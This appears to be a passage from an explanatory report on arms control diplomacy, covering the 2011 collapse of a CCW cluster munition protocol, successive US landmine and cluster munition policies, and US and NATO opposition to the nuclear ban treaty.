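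Ganev asked whether any party opposed the amended protocol. The Honduran delegate was surprised by the question, since Costa Rica had just spoken for 50 countries that did. Norway, Uruguay, Austria and Ecuador confirmed their opposition, and Mexico suggested that Ganev declare there was no consensus. Nigeria's delegate remarked that, in a less enlightened setting, the question might sound like an invitation for anyone willing to oppose the United States to stand up. Ganev proposed deleting the decision, and the conference agreed.

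The 50 countries included five NATO members: Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Slovenia and Spain. Afghanistan was also among them, three years after the United States pressed it for a flexible reading of the Oslo treaty. Switzerland and New Zealand criticised the text separately. Israel complained that the group included countries that did not belong to the CCW and members that had never attended an expert session. The complaint had some basis, since Nigeria was only an observer. But Norway, Austria and Mexico had argued against the draft for years, and any one of them could have stopped it under the consensus rule.

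One state's objection could have blocked the protocol, but the opponents had good reason to act as a group. A single objector would have faced the United States alone and been blamed for leaving millions of munitions unregulated, while a group of 50 could present its refusal as a widely held view. Poland's delegate accused the group of obstruction and pointed out that it was not a majority. The CCW had 114 parties, so the protocol might well have passed in an ordinary vote.

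The United States had used the same consensus rule in 2006 to block negotiations on cluster munitions. That veto left no treaty specific to the weapon, which suited states with large arsenals. By 2011 the Oslo treaty was in force, and the smaller states could let the CCW talks fail knowing it would remain the only such treaty. The holdouts needed everyone's agreement to get a treaty they preferred.

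### Was it right to refuse?

Danon told the conference that it was gambling on the Oslo treaty's ability to restrain countries that had not joined it. Denmark had endorsed Costa Rica's statement but also saw value in continuing work on a protocol. The protocol's opponents gave up something, but how much depends on whether the holdouts would have ratified it and what it would have required of them in a war.

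The refusal in Geneva removed a possible legal barrier to US shipments of cluster artillery shells to Ukraine, which began in July 2023. The United States had already ratified all five existing CCW protocols, so it would plausibly have accepted a sixth. The transfer rules would then have allowed the shipments only if the shells had a safeguard, met the 1 percent standard or fell under one of the narrow exceptions. Any shells made in the 1980s would also have had to be sent under a security agreement that predated the protocol.

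The protocol would have done much less to limit the use of cluster munitions in that war. If it had entered into force in 2013, a country could have deferred its prohibition on keeping unsafe munitions until 2025. The version put forward on the last afternoon had no rules on using them in the meantime. The protocol's supporters could have adopted it among themselves outside the CCW, as Norway and its partners had done with the ban, but they did not, which suggests that the other members' approval was an important part of what they wanted.

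The conference left no mandate for further work on cluster munitions. The American delegation said that the United States would continue to apply its own voluntary policy and encouraged other countries to take similar steps.

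## National weapons policies offered in place of treaty membership

The voluntary policy that the American delegation cited in November 2011 was a Pentagon memorandum from 2008. The United States has responded to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions with a series of such documents, which adopt part of a ban without creating a legal obligation to other states. A president or defence secretary can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a successor can withdraw it the same way. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, has counted seven American landmine policies since 1996 and called the approach erratic.

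### Landmine deadlines that fell to later presidents

President Clinton set target dates for replacing antipersonnel mines of 2003 outside Korea and 2006 for Korea. He said the programme would "eliminate all antipersonnel land mines from America's arsenal", according to the White House transcript. In the previous 18 months, the United States had destroyed 1.5 million persistent mines, which lack self-destruct and self-deactivation features and can stay dangerous for decades. It planned to destroy another 1.5 million by 1999, keeping only the persistent mines meant for the Korean border.

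In a 1998 directive, Clinton added a promise that the United States would sign the treaty by 2006, five years after he was due to leave office, if it had found and fielded suitable alternatives to its antipersonnel mines and mixed anti-tank systems.

In February 2004 the Bush administration announced that the United States would not join the Mine Ban Treaty because the treaty would take away a military capability it needed. The administration dropped Clinton's target dates and kept self-destructing mines indefinitely for use anywhere. In return, it promised to give up all persistent mines after 2010, including anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not cover. Until then, it would keep persistent antipersonnel mines only for Korea.

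The Pentagon kept this promise. By 2020 it had no persistent mines in its operational inventory, according to a question-and-answer page from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). The 2010 deadline was probably easier to meet than Clinton's deadlines because the armed forces could replace persistent mines with existing self-destructing ones, while Clinton had required them to find substitutes for both types.

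### Korea as the last exception

The Obama administration reviewed U.S. landmine policy for five years. On 27 June 2014, the last day of a Mine Ban Treaty review conference in Mozambique, it announced an immediate end to producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines, as Just Security reported. On 22 September the Pentagon added that it would not use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula, or "assist, encourage or induce" others outside the peninsula to break the treaty's rules, according to *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014), published by the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS. The administration also promised to destroy all stocks not needed to defend South Korea.

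Korea remained an exception partly because of the fear of a North Korean invasion. ICBL's *The Korean Exception and the Mine Ban Treaty* (2016), a speech by the campaign's director, Megan Burke, gives another reason. In a war, American officers would command South Korean troops, whose country had not joined the treaty and could still use mines. If the United States had joined, its officers would have been bound by a ban that did not apply to those troops.

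Burke observed that the 2014 U.S. landmine policy largely made existing practice official. Since the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had used a single antipersonnel mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States had produced no antipersonnel mines since 1997, and Congress had barred exports in 1992. Its stockpile had fallen from more than 10 million in 2002 to about 3 million.

The Trump administration cancelled Obama's policy on 31 January 2020. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) removed the geographic limit and let the military's regional commanders authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". It kept the ban on using persistent mines and required every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that would deactivate it. The memorandum justified the change by citing long-term competition between states and the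 value of mines against a larger enemy force.

In April 2021 the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that President Biden intended to reverse the 2020 policy and had begun a review, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). Biden reversed the policy in June 2022. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes the new policy as a near-global ban on use, production, transfer and stockpiling. The new policy kept the Korean exception and renewed the promise to work towards joining the treaty.

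### The transfers of 2024 and the memorandum of 2025

Biden departed from this policy in November and December 2024, when the United States announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Abramson reports that the United States called this a "limited exception" to its ban on transfers. Supporters argued that self-destruct mechanisms made the mines safer, while FCNL cited experts who warned that the mechanisms often fail. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called the mines "very important" for stopping Russian attacks. But Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, and Taipei Times (2024) reported that the treaty's members said receiving the mines would be a "direct violation" of it.

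On 2 December 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum (Department of War, 2025) replacing Biden's policy. The memorandum repeats much of the 2020 text. It again removes the geographic limit, forbids the use of persistent mines and lets regional commanders authorise the use of non-persistent mines and inform the secretary afterwards.

The two memorandums differ on stockpiles. Under the 2020 memorandum, the Pentagon would continue destroying any persistent mines in its inactive stocks. The 2025 memorandum allows it to destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work, so any usable persistent mines would stay in storage. The interim policy still forbids using them in combat, but that ban is not among the five features Hegseth listed for the permanent policy. A recommendation on the permanent policy was due in early March 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published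 a final version.

| Policy | Given up | Kept | Main justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton, 1997–1998 | Persistent mines outside Korea; self-destructing ones by target dates | All types in Korea until alternatives were ready | Protecting troops, especially in Korea |
| Bush, 2004 | All persistent mines after 2010 | Self-destructing mines anywhere | The treaty would remove a needed capability |
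| Obama, 2014 | Production, and use outside Korea | Mines for Korea | The defence of South Korea |
| Trump, 2020 | Persistent mines | Self-destructing mines anywhere | Competition between states |
| Biden, 2022 | Use, production and transfer outside Korea | Mines for Korea | Reducing civilian harm while defending South Korea |
| Trump, 2025 (interim) | Use of persistent mines | Self-destructing mines anywhere; all usable stocks | A more dangerous security environment |

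In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, photographs showed American anti-tank mines in a residential area near Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this appeared to be the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The mines came from Gator, an air-dropped system that can scatter anti-tank and antipersonnel mines together, like the mixed systems Clinton had refused to give up. An analyst quoted by Common Dreams saw no antipersonnel mines in the pictures, though some might not have been found. Using only anti-tank mines would not have violated Biden's policy or the treaty. Scattering both types would have violated Biden's policy, but the interim policy allows it.

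### The 1 percent standard for cluster munitions

Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, signed the cluster munition policy on 19 June 2008, less than three weeks after governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Under its original terms, from the end of 2018 American forces would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The policy gave the armed forces ten years to replace most of their stock and allowed any cluster munition that met the 1 percent limit.

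The standard had some practical effect. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* records that in 2015 the United States began producing a rocket warhead with 160,000 tungsten fragments and no submunitions, one of several replacements for weapons that could not meet the standard. Congress had applied the same 1 percent limit to exports, first in a one-year law of December 2007. It has since repeated the limit in annual spending laws, although Common Dreams' *Middle East and North Africa US Cuts Cluster Bomb Supply* (2009) described the limit's renewal as a permanent ban. By 2011 only one American cluster munition qualified for export. Textron, its manufacturer and the last American producer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it was stopping production because orders had fallen and sales approvals were hard to get.

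The Pentagon dropped the deadline on 30 November 2017, 13 months before it would have taken effect. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan allowed commanders to approve the use of older munitions to meet "immediate warfighting demand". New purchases had to meet at least one of three conditions: a failure rate of 1 percent or less, a set of technical safeguards, or a design that the Convention on Cluster Munitions did not prohibit. The Pentagon called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" and argued that they could cause less unintended damage than single large explosives.

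President Biden approved transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine on 7 July 2023 despite the export limit. The limit had no waiver provision, but a White House official said the president could bypass it under the Foreign Assistance Act by declaring the aid vital to American security. On 13 July, the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against prohibiting the transfers. The administration had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

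American policy has since become even less restrained. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). That December the United States voted against the annual UN resolution on the convention for the first time, after abstaining since 2015. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies. One of the companies was from Bulgaria, a member of the convention.

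### What a 1 percent failure rate means

The M864, one of the shells the United States apparently sent to Ukraine, holds 72 submunitions. Firing 1,000 of these shells would scatter 72,000 submunitions, and a failure rate of 1 percent would leave 720 of them unexploded. If failures were independent, about half the shells would leave at least one dud.

| Failure rate | Duds from 1,000 M864 shells |
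| --- | --- |
| 1 percent, the 2008 standard | 720 |
| 2.35 percent, the maximum the Pentagon claimed for shells sent to Ukraine | 1,692 |
| 6 to 14 percent, the historical range for these submunitions | 4,320 to 10,080 |

The Pentagon said its test data were classified, so outsiders could not check the 2.35 percent figure. Tests can produce lower failure rates than combat even when no one falsifies the results. A submunition of this type arms itself as it falls and explodes when it hits the ground hard enough. Wind can disturb its fall, and soft soil or dense vegetation can cushion the impact. A rate measured over hard, open ground may therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to the rate in a wet field. The export law covers such differences by applying its 1 percent limit "across the range of intended operational environments".

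Testing also requires large samples. If 300 submunitions all explode, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, but only under the conditions of that test. In 2020 Pentagon officials put the chance of a self-destructing landmine remaining active after its set period at 6 in 1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). Demonstrating that directly with the same confidence would take about 500,000 trials without a failure. The officials may have multiplied the failure rates of the self-destruct mechanism and its backup, which is valid only if the two fail independently.

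### Statements by Russia and China

Russia and China have publicised reductions in their landmine stocks. Russia declared in 2010 that it had destroyed 10 million mines, including antipersonnel mines. China told the ICBL in 2014 that it held 5 million antipersonnel mines, fewer than the 110 million that Landmine Monitor had cited. These two figures came from different sources, so the difference between them does not measure a reduction.

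Smaller stocks leave a country with fewer mines to use, lose or sell, but neither statement limited future use. Russia later used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. South Korea has made a more specific commitment by barring mine exports since 1997, although it was still producing mines as recently as 2011.

### Revoking a policy and leaving a treaty

A national policy can take effect years before a treaty is adopted. The United States banned landmine exports five years before governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, and the Pentagon destroyed its first 1.5 million persistent mines before any government had signed it. The effects can also outlast the policy, because a later president who withdraws it cannot restore destroyed mines, and closed production lines may stay closed. When the Pentagon ordered new cluster munitions from Israel in 2025, the last American manufacturer had been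 out of the business for nine years.

A national promise about future use is much easier to undo than treaty membership. Hegseth's memorandum reversing such a promise took effect the day it was signed, 17 days before The Washington Post revealed it. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, but their governments needed parliamentary approval and then had to give six months' notice. The last of these withdrawals, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

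Leaving a treaty in peacetime still has limited consequences. Forty-seven countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition ban, but a review conference paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) described it as an exercise of national sovereignty. The difference between a national policy and a treaty is greater in wartime, when a government has the most reason to want the weapon back. An American president can make an exception to national policy during a war, as Biden did for transfers to Ukraine. Ukraine cannot lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty while it is fighting, and when it claimed to have suspended the treaty in July 2025, the other members ruled that the treaty did not allow suspension. The ruling has not stopped Ukraine from using mines, but it has left the government in open breach of a legal obligation that the United States did not have.

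## Nuclear-armed states and the nuclear ban treaty

National policies let the United States partly give up a conventional weapon while staying outside a ban. This was harder to do with nuclear weapons, because many of its allies depend on them. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States makes this promise to NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. An ally that joined a nuclear ban would be giving up that protection as well as refusing to help with an American weapon. The United States had worked through allies that took part in the cluster munition talks, but it tried to keep its allies out of the talks on a nuclear ban.

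### The American paper of October 2016

In late October 2016 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was due to vote on whether to open negotiations on a ban. On 17 October the US mission to NATO circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial document, on the military effects of a ban. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif 2016), drawing on a copy obtained by Arms Control Today, reported that the mission urged allies and partners to vote against the negotiations and "not to merely abstain". The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN 2016), which also had the paper, said the mission asked them not to join the talks if they began anyway. Campaigners had this document within weeks, while they could still use it, unlike the leaked cables on cluster munitions, which surfaced years after the event.

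The Americans had no draft treaty, so they worked from a list of possible provisions that a UN working group had attached to its report earlier that year. They argued that at least nine of these provisions would directly affect America's ability to keep its promises in Europe and Asia. Hall (2016) quoted the arguments at length in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence*. Hall worked for ICAN's German branch, so a campaigner selected the passages, but they are specific.

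The first argument was that if the treaty banned assistance, an ally that helped the United States plan or train for nuclear use would be in violation. Second, the US Navy neither confirms nor denies that a particular vessel carries nuclear weapons, and the Americans thought a ban would make that policy impossible to maintain in allied ports. They also expected to lose the use of nuclear-capable aircraft for "assurance missions", flights meant to show an ally that the United States would defend it.

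The paper's most far-reaching claim was that a signatory might believe the law required it to block all nuclear cooperation in NATO, even cooperation it took no part in. NATO decides by consensus, so one such member could seriously disrupt the alliance. The Americans expected most allies to hold firm but feared that others would "feel pressured to pull back", splitting the alliance over deterrence. They also warned that a treaty could affect states that never joined it, and could have effects before it entered into force, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they wait to ratify. A reader quoted that passage in the comments on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty*.

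The Dutch peace group PAX answered several of these points in No Nukes' *NATO and a nuclear ban*. PAX objected that the working group had compiled every suggestion it received without judging any, and that negotiators would surely drop some. It answered the claim that a ban would stop all American aircraft from crossing allied airspace by saying that Iceland, Denmark and Norway already restricted port visits by nuclear-capable ships and had remained in NATO. It conceded that a treaty might keep NATO members out of operations involving nuclear weapons.

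The treaty's final text partly supports each side. Article 1 bans stationing nuclear weapons on a member's territory, so the Americans were right about basing. The treaty does not mention transit, planning or training, and any restriction on those has to come from its general ban on assistance.

ICAN saw a contradiction in Washington calling a ban without nuclear-armed states meaningless while warning its allies of serious military consequences. Both claims can be true, since a treaty may remove no warheads from the United States or Russia and still close an allied port to an American ship. But the American ambassador Robert Wood had also asked the First Committee whether the treaty would be "for political, not practical effect". The private paper, dated three days later, undercuts the public suggestion that a ban would have no practical effect.

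### The vote and the Dutch abstention

On 27 October the committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to convene a negotiating conference in 2017. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted no. China unexpectedly abstained, as did India and Pakistan, and North Korea voted yes. A Russian official, Vladimir Yermakov, used stronger language than any Western government, calling an early ban "catastrophic" and "treacherous".

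Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained even though the American paper had asked allies not to. The Dutch parliament had pressed the government to support the resolution, and the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, said the country sincerely supported a ban but had problems with this text.

The paper's request is documented, but its effect on the vote can only be inferred, because most NATO governments had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades and might have voted no without being asked. The Dutch case shows that a determined parliament could outweigh the request.

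The evidence of pressure on states outside NATO is weaker. Hall reported hearing that some governments had been made to understand that a yes vote might put relationships "under strain", and that others privately admitted they did not want to endanger their applications to join the alliance. Hall also saw the Afghan delegate leave the room just before the vote and return for later ones. At least seven states that voted on all the committee's other resolutions missed this one. Pressure could explain their absence, but governments can also skip a vote to avoid a dispute without having been threatened.

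France's foreign ministry also lobbied French members of the European Parliament by letter, asking them to reject a resolution in favour of the negotiations. ICAN published the letter. In the First Committee, the French ambassador Alice Guitton said on behalf of France, Britain and the United States that a ban would "distract attention" from practical disarmament. The three governments also argued that a ban would make consensus impossible at the next review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Hall suspected a veiled threat to abandon existing commitments, but that reading goes beyond the evidence. Hall also reported that Thomas Countryman, a senior American official, had said the United States would continue to honour the NPT.

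### The boycott and NATO's reply

When the conference opened in New York on 27 March 2017, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, and envoys from Britain, France and other allies announced their opposition outside the General Assembly hall, as described in Bloomberg's *Trump's UN Envoy Seeks to Derail Nuclear Ban Conference* (2017). About 40 nations boycotted the conference, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*.

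The boycott denied the conference some legitimacy, but it also gave the boycotters less influence over the treaty's text. At the cluster munition talks in Dublin in 2008, America's allies had won Article 21 on joint operations by negotiating hard as a group. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the New York talks, and the nuclear treaty has no such clause. Its ban on assistance applies "in any way", a phrase that the cluster munition negotiators had removed.

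Hill (2021), in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, gives two reasons for the Dutch presence at the negotiations. A motion proposed in parliament in April 2016 had urged the government to take an active part, and the Netherlands was chairing a preparatory meeting for the NPT and needed to follow every disarmament process. On 7 July 2017 the Dutch delegation called for a vote on the final text and cast the only vote against it, while Singapore abstained. The Dutch said the treaty was incompatible with their NATO commitments, had inadequate verification provisions and undermined the NPT.

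The United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement against the treaty the day it was adopted. In February 2020 they reaffirmed at the UN Security Council that they would neither sign nor ratify it.

On 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature, NATO said in a statement that a ban that engaged no nuclear-armed state would not reduce arsenals and might divide countries facing a common threat from North Korea. It called on its partners and any other country considering the treaty to "seriously reflect" on the implications. The allies also rejected any argument that the treaty contributed to customary international law. This rejection helps preserve their claim to be exempt, as persistent objectors, from any customary rule that might emerge.

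Allies had negotiated the wording of the first statement since July, and all 29 had to agree to it. NATO's deputy secretary general, Rose Gottemoeller, said such statements were rare. In December 2020, a month before the treaty entered into force, the allies adopted a second one, which again called the ban "at odds with the existing non-proliferation and disarmament architecture". Neither public statement attaches a penalty to joining the treaty, but both made clear to partner governments that joining meant opposing a position every ally had endorsed.

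### The warning to Sweden

Sweden faced that problem more acutely than most countries. It was not yet a NATO member but had grown closer to the alliance out of concern about Russia. It had also voted for the negotiations in 2016 and for the treaty in 2017. Later that year, Swedish newspapers reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, warning that signing would damage military cooperation between their countries. The government commissioned an inquiry into the consequences of joining. The inquiry's report was published in January 2019, and that July the government announced that Sweden would not sign.

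The press reports are reasonable evidence of a warning, but they do not show that the warning decided the matter, because Sweden had its own reasons to protect its ties with NATO. Hill found that NATO partners that stayed out of the treaty often cited possible effects on their security and their cooperation with the alliance.

Even without a letter, NATO's rules gave partners grounds for this worry, because every ally must approve a partner's cooperation plan and any one of them can block an activity. But these activities did not involve nuclear weapons, and Hill thought partners had a vaguer fear that supporting the treaty would affect the rest of the relationship. Austria, Ireland, Malta and Kazakhstan belonged to the same partnership programme and joined the treaty anyway. Sweden had more to lose because it wanted much closer military ties than Austria or Ireland did.

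### The letter of October 2020

By October 2020, 47 states had ratified the treaty, three short of the 50 needed for it to enter into force. The Associated Press then obtained a letter in which the United States asked governments that had ratified to withdraw. The United States wrote that the five original nuclear powers "stand unified in our opposition to the potential repercussions" of the treaty (Washington Examiner, *US calls for UN members to ditch nuclear weapons ban*). It now counted China, which had abstained in 2016, among the opponents. It also claimed the support of its NATO allies (Common Dreams, 2020).

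*U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) describes a US letter urging governments that had joined the treaty to withdraw. In the article, Beatrice Fihn, the head of ICAN, called the pressure unprecedented and accused Washington of telling members to break their obligation to promote the treaty to others. The letter is the clearest documented case of direct pressure on governments that had already joined, and it failed. The fiftieth ratification came on 24 October 2020, three days after the news report, and the treaty had 52 parties when it entered into force in January 2021.

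The timing may explain the failure, since a government that had completed a parliamentary ratification would have had to reverse itself publicly at American request. Many of these countries also had no American nuclear protection to lose, so the United States had little leverage over them. Its warnings had more influence on Sweden and the members of NATO.

### What the nuclear-armed states proposed instead

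In 2011 the United States responded to the cluster munition ban by backing a weaker rival protocol. It did not propose a weaker alternative to the nuclear ban. Instead, it and its allies defended step-by-step disarmament and the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later promoted a dialogue on the conditions for disarmament.

The method was step-by-step disarmament, in which states negotiate a series of limited agreements and verify each one before moving on. Wood told the First Committee in October 2016 that the United States was ready for further cuts with Russia and for a treaty ending the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads. He blamed other, unnamed states for refusing. According to a United Nations record, another speaker in that debate called the action plan that NPT members adopted in 2010 the "gold standard" and argued that the necessary steps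 were already known.

Ban supporters replied that hardly anyone was taking those steps. Hall wrote that the nuclear-armed members of the NPT had fulfilled none of the plan's actions by 2016 and had produced a glossary of terms that the plan did not ask for. The record since then has been worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and allAfrica reported that this left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The United States has also never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, one of the steps its allies most often recommend. This record weakens the claim that a ban interrupted a successful process, though it does not prove that a ban works better.

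The holdouts preferred to work through the NPT, and their objection to a second treaty was partly legal and partly political. Article 18 of the ban preserves members' obligations under other agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics took this to place the ban above the NPT. They suggested, for example, that a member might refuse peaceful nuclear cooperation with a nuclear-armed state by arguing that it was prohibited assistance. Caughley and Afina (2020), in *NATO and the Frameworks of Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament*, also concluded that the ban would prevail for states in both treaties if the two conflicted. However, Norwegian legal scholars found it hard to identify an actual conflict between the treaties, and a 2018 Swiss government study found none.

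Critics worried that a government might use the ban as a substitute for the NPT to avoid stricter inspections. Like the NPT, the ban requires members to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither treaty requires the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, so a government that moved from one to the other would gain little. Critics had a stronger case about verifying the destruction of warheads. The ban leaves that job to a "competent international authority" that its members still have to designate, and Hill called the mechanism clearly underdeveloped.

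In 2018 the United States began promoting a series of discussions, later called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. Governments would talk about the security problems that lead states to keep nuclear weapons, on the theory that disarmament becomes possible once those problems ease. The discussions had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of the ban argued that disarmament can itself improve security. Governments have negotiated arms control in tense periods before, which counts against waiting for good conditions. However, those agreements were between states that both had weapons to limit in exchange.

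### Could a NATO member join?

Article 1 bans possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and stationing them on a member's territory. It also forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. How much a NATO member would have to change its behaviour if it joined depends mostly on what those three verbs cover.

| Conduct | Relevant prohibition | Would the treaty allow it? |
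| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting American nuclear weapons | Stationing | No, and neither side disputes this |
| Helping to plan or train for nuclear strikes | Assistance | No, in the American view; PAX also expected limits on nuclear operations |
| Endorsing alliance documents that foresee nuclear use | Encouragement | No, according to a group of Norwegian legal scholars |
| Accepting the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons | Threats, encouragement | Disputed: Hill doubted that it amounts to a threat, but Harvard Law School's human rights clinic thought a member must renounce it |
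| Fighting a conventional war beside a nuclear-armed ally | Assistance | Yes, if the member's own task has no link to a prohibited activity |
| Belonging to an alliance with nuclear-armed states | None | Yes, according to the Harvard clinic |

Those who think a NATO member could join the ban treaty point out that the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Its Article 5 obliges each ally to respond to an attack with "such action as it deems necessary", so no ally has a legal duty to support a nuclear response. Norwegian scholars concluded in 2018 that Norway could join the ban treaty if it distanced itself from alliance documents endorsing the possible use of nuclear weapons.

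Campaigners add that allies already differ on nuclear policy. France, for example, has never joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. *Why NATO Members Should Join the UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons* (Lennane and Wright, 2021), written for ICAN, argued that allies should settle questions about military cooperation through practice, as they did after the landmine and cluster munition bans.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. An American bomber can usually carry something other than a cluster munition, and NATO never defined itself by those weapons. But it does call itself a nuclear alliance, and a member that rejected nuclear deterrence would be rejecting part of the strategy the other members expected to use to defend it.

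The case against joining is therefore mainly political. In March 2017, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that a ban could create pressure to remove American weapons from European bases and reopen old quarrels in NATO, just as Russia was making nuclear threats. Hill accepted that joining might be legally possible but expected the other allies to penalize any ally that joined, perhaps by excluding it from nuclear planning or retaliating on unrelated matters it cared about. The Norwegian scholars also conceded that some allies would see joining as a breach of solidarity.

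War would be the hardest test for a NATO member that had joined the ban. If the alliance were defending its eastern border and began to discuss using nuclear weapons, that member could keep its infantry in the field, since defending a town with conventional weapons does not assist a nuclear strike. Its officers at headquarters would find it harder to comply if their work against enemy air defences also cleared a path for nuclear-armed aircraft. Its ambassador would have to oppose nuclear use when the alliance most wanted to appear united.

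A NATO member could probably join the treaty lawfully, but only after removing any nuclear weapons on its soil, withdrawing from nuclear planning and renouncing the alliance's nuclear doctrine. The practical effect of giving up American nuclear protection is unclear, because the United States could still deter an attack on that country for its own reasons, and Russia could not rule that out.

### Allies as observers

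Under Article 8 of the treaty, states that have not joined can attend its meetings as observers. They may speak and submit papers but not vote. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, observed the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022. The Netherlands did not return in 2023, but Norway did, and told the meeting that its presence was not a step towards joining and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence.

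Norway did not attend the treaty meeting in 2025. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, later attributed this to heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO, while defending the value of attending disarmament talks. On 25 November 2026, five days before the first review conference, he told parliament that the government had not decided whether to send an observer. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reported that no Norwegian delegation was at the opening. The other NATO members were also absent.

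Japan announced on 24 November that it would not attend the review conference of the nuclear ban treaty. The foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's policy of nuclear deterrence and that attending would "send the wrong message". The mayor of Hiroshima, Kazumi Matsui, called the decision contrary to the wishes of the survivors of the atomic bombings, according to *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026).

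*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members closed the review conference on 4 December with a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts," called on all other states to join, and promised dialogue with those that had not. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News reported. The fund would have relied on voluntary contributions, so the absence of wealthy allies may affect it more than the declaration.

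### American pressure or fear of Russia?

NATO allies were refusing to join the treaty before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All but one had voted against negotiations by 2016, and none has signed since. Russia had annexed Crimea before that vote, so fear of Russia was part of the context, but the allies had also depended on American weapons since NATO's first years. The United States was mostly asking them to continue an existing policy.

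New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand, which ICAN counts as American allies, have all joined the treaty, so an alliance with the United States does not rule out membership. None relies on American nuclear weapons as openly as Japan or the NATO members do. This suggests that allies stay out more because they rely on these weapons than because the United States objects to the treaty, although Washington also had less reason to press countries where it planned no nuclear operations.

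Observers at the treaty's meetings take on far fewer legal obligations than members. Four NATO states observed the meeting in Vienna, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that fear of Russia alone does not keep allies away. They stopped attending over the next three years, as the war went on and the alliance put more weight on a united position.

Eide's explanation for 2025 combines the threat from Russia with the need for allied unity. Allies demand unity of one another, and the United States had asked for it in almost the same terms in 2016. The documented American requests concern voting, negotiating and ratifying. The United States may later have asked allies privately not to observe, but the public evidence in Norway's case consists of the government's own reasons, which are plausible for a country that borders Russia. As Norway's fear of Russia grew,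 it needed the alliance more and had more reason to avoid irritating the other members by sending a diplomat to New York.

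## What the bans changed among states outside them

Fear of Russia helps explain Norway's absence from the nuclear ban's meetings, and it also led five other NATO members to leave the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026. For most of the treaty's history, countries had been moving away from antipersonnel mines, and even some that refused to join had stopped making them or selling them abroad. Supporters of the bans credit stigma, while sceptics think armies had simply lost interest in the weapon.

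### Production, trade and use outside the treaties

More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or had not ruled it out. Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the Mine Ban Treaty with this drop and with a "virtual end" to transfers. Most of the countries that stopped production are treaty members, which were legally required to stop. Among countries outside the treaty, the United States has stopped making antipersonnel mines and South Korea has barred exports. There is less evidence about stockpiles. The American stockpile has shrunk, but outsiders cannot check the reductions that Russia and China have announced.

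The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new use of antipersonnel mines by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. The Monitor now counts 35 countries outside it, so it found new use by four of them, or about one in nine. That low proportion makes the ban look more effective than it is, since most of the other 31 were not fighting a war in which they might have wanted mines.

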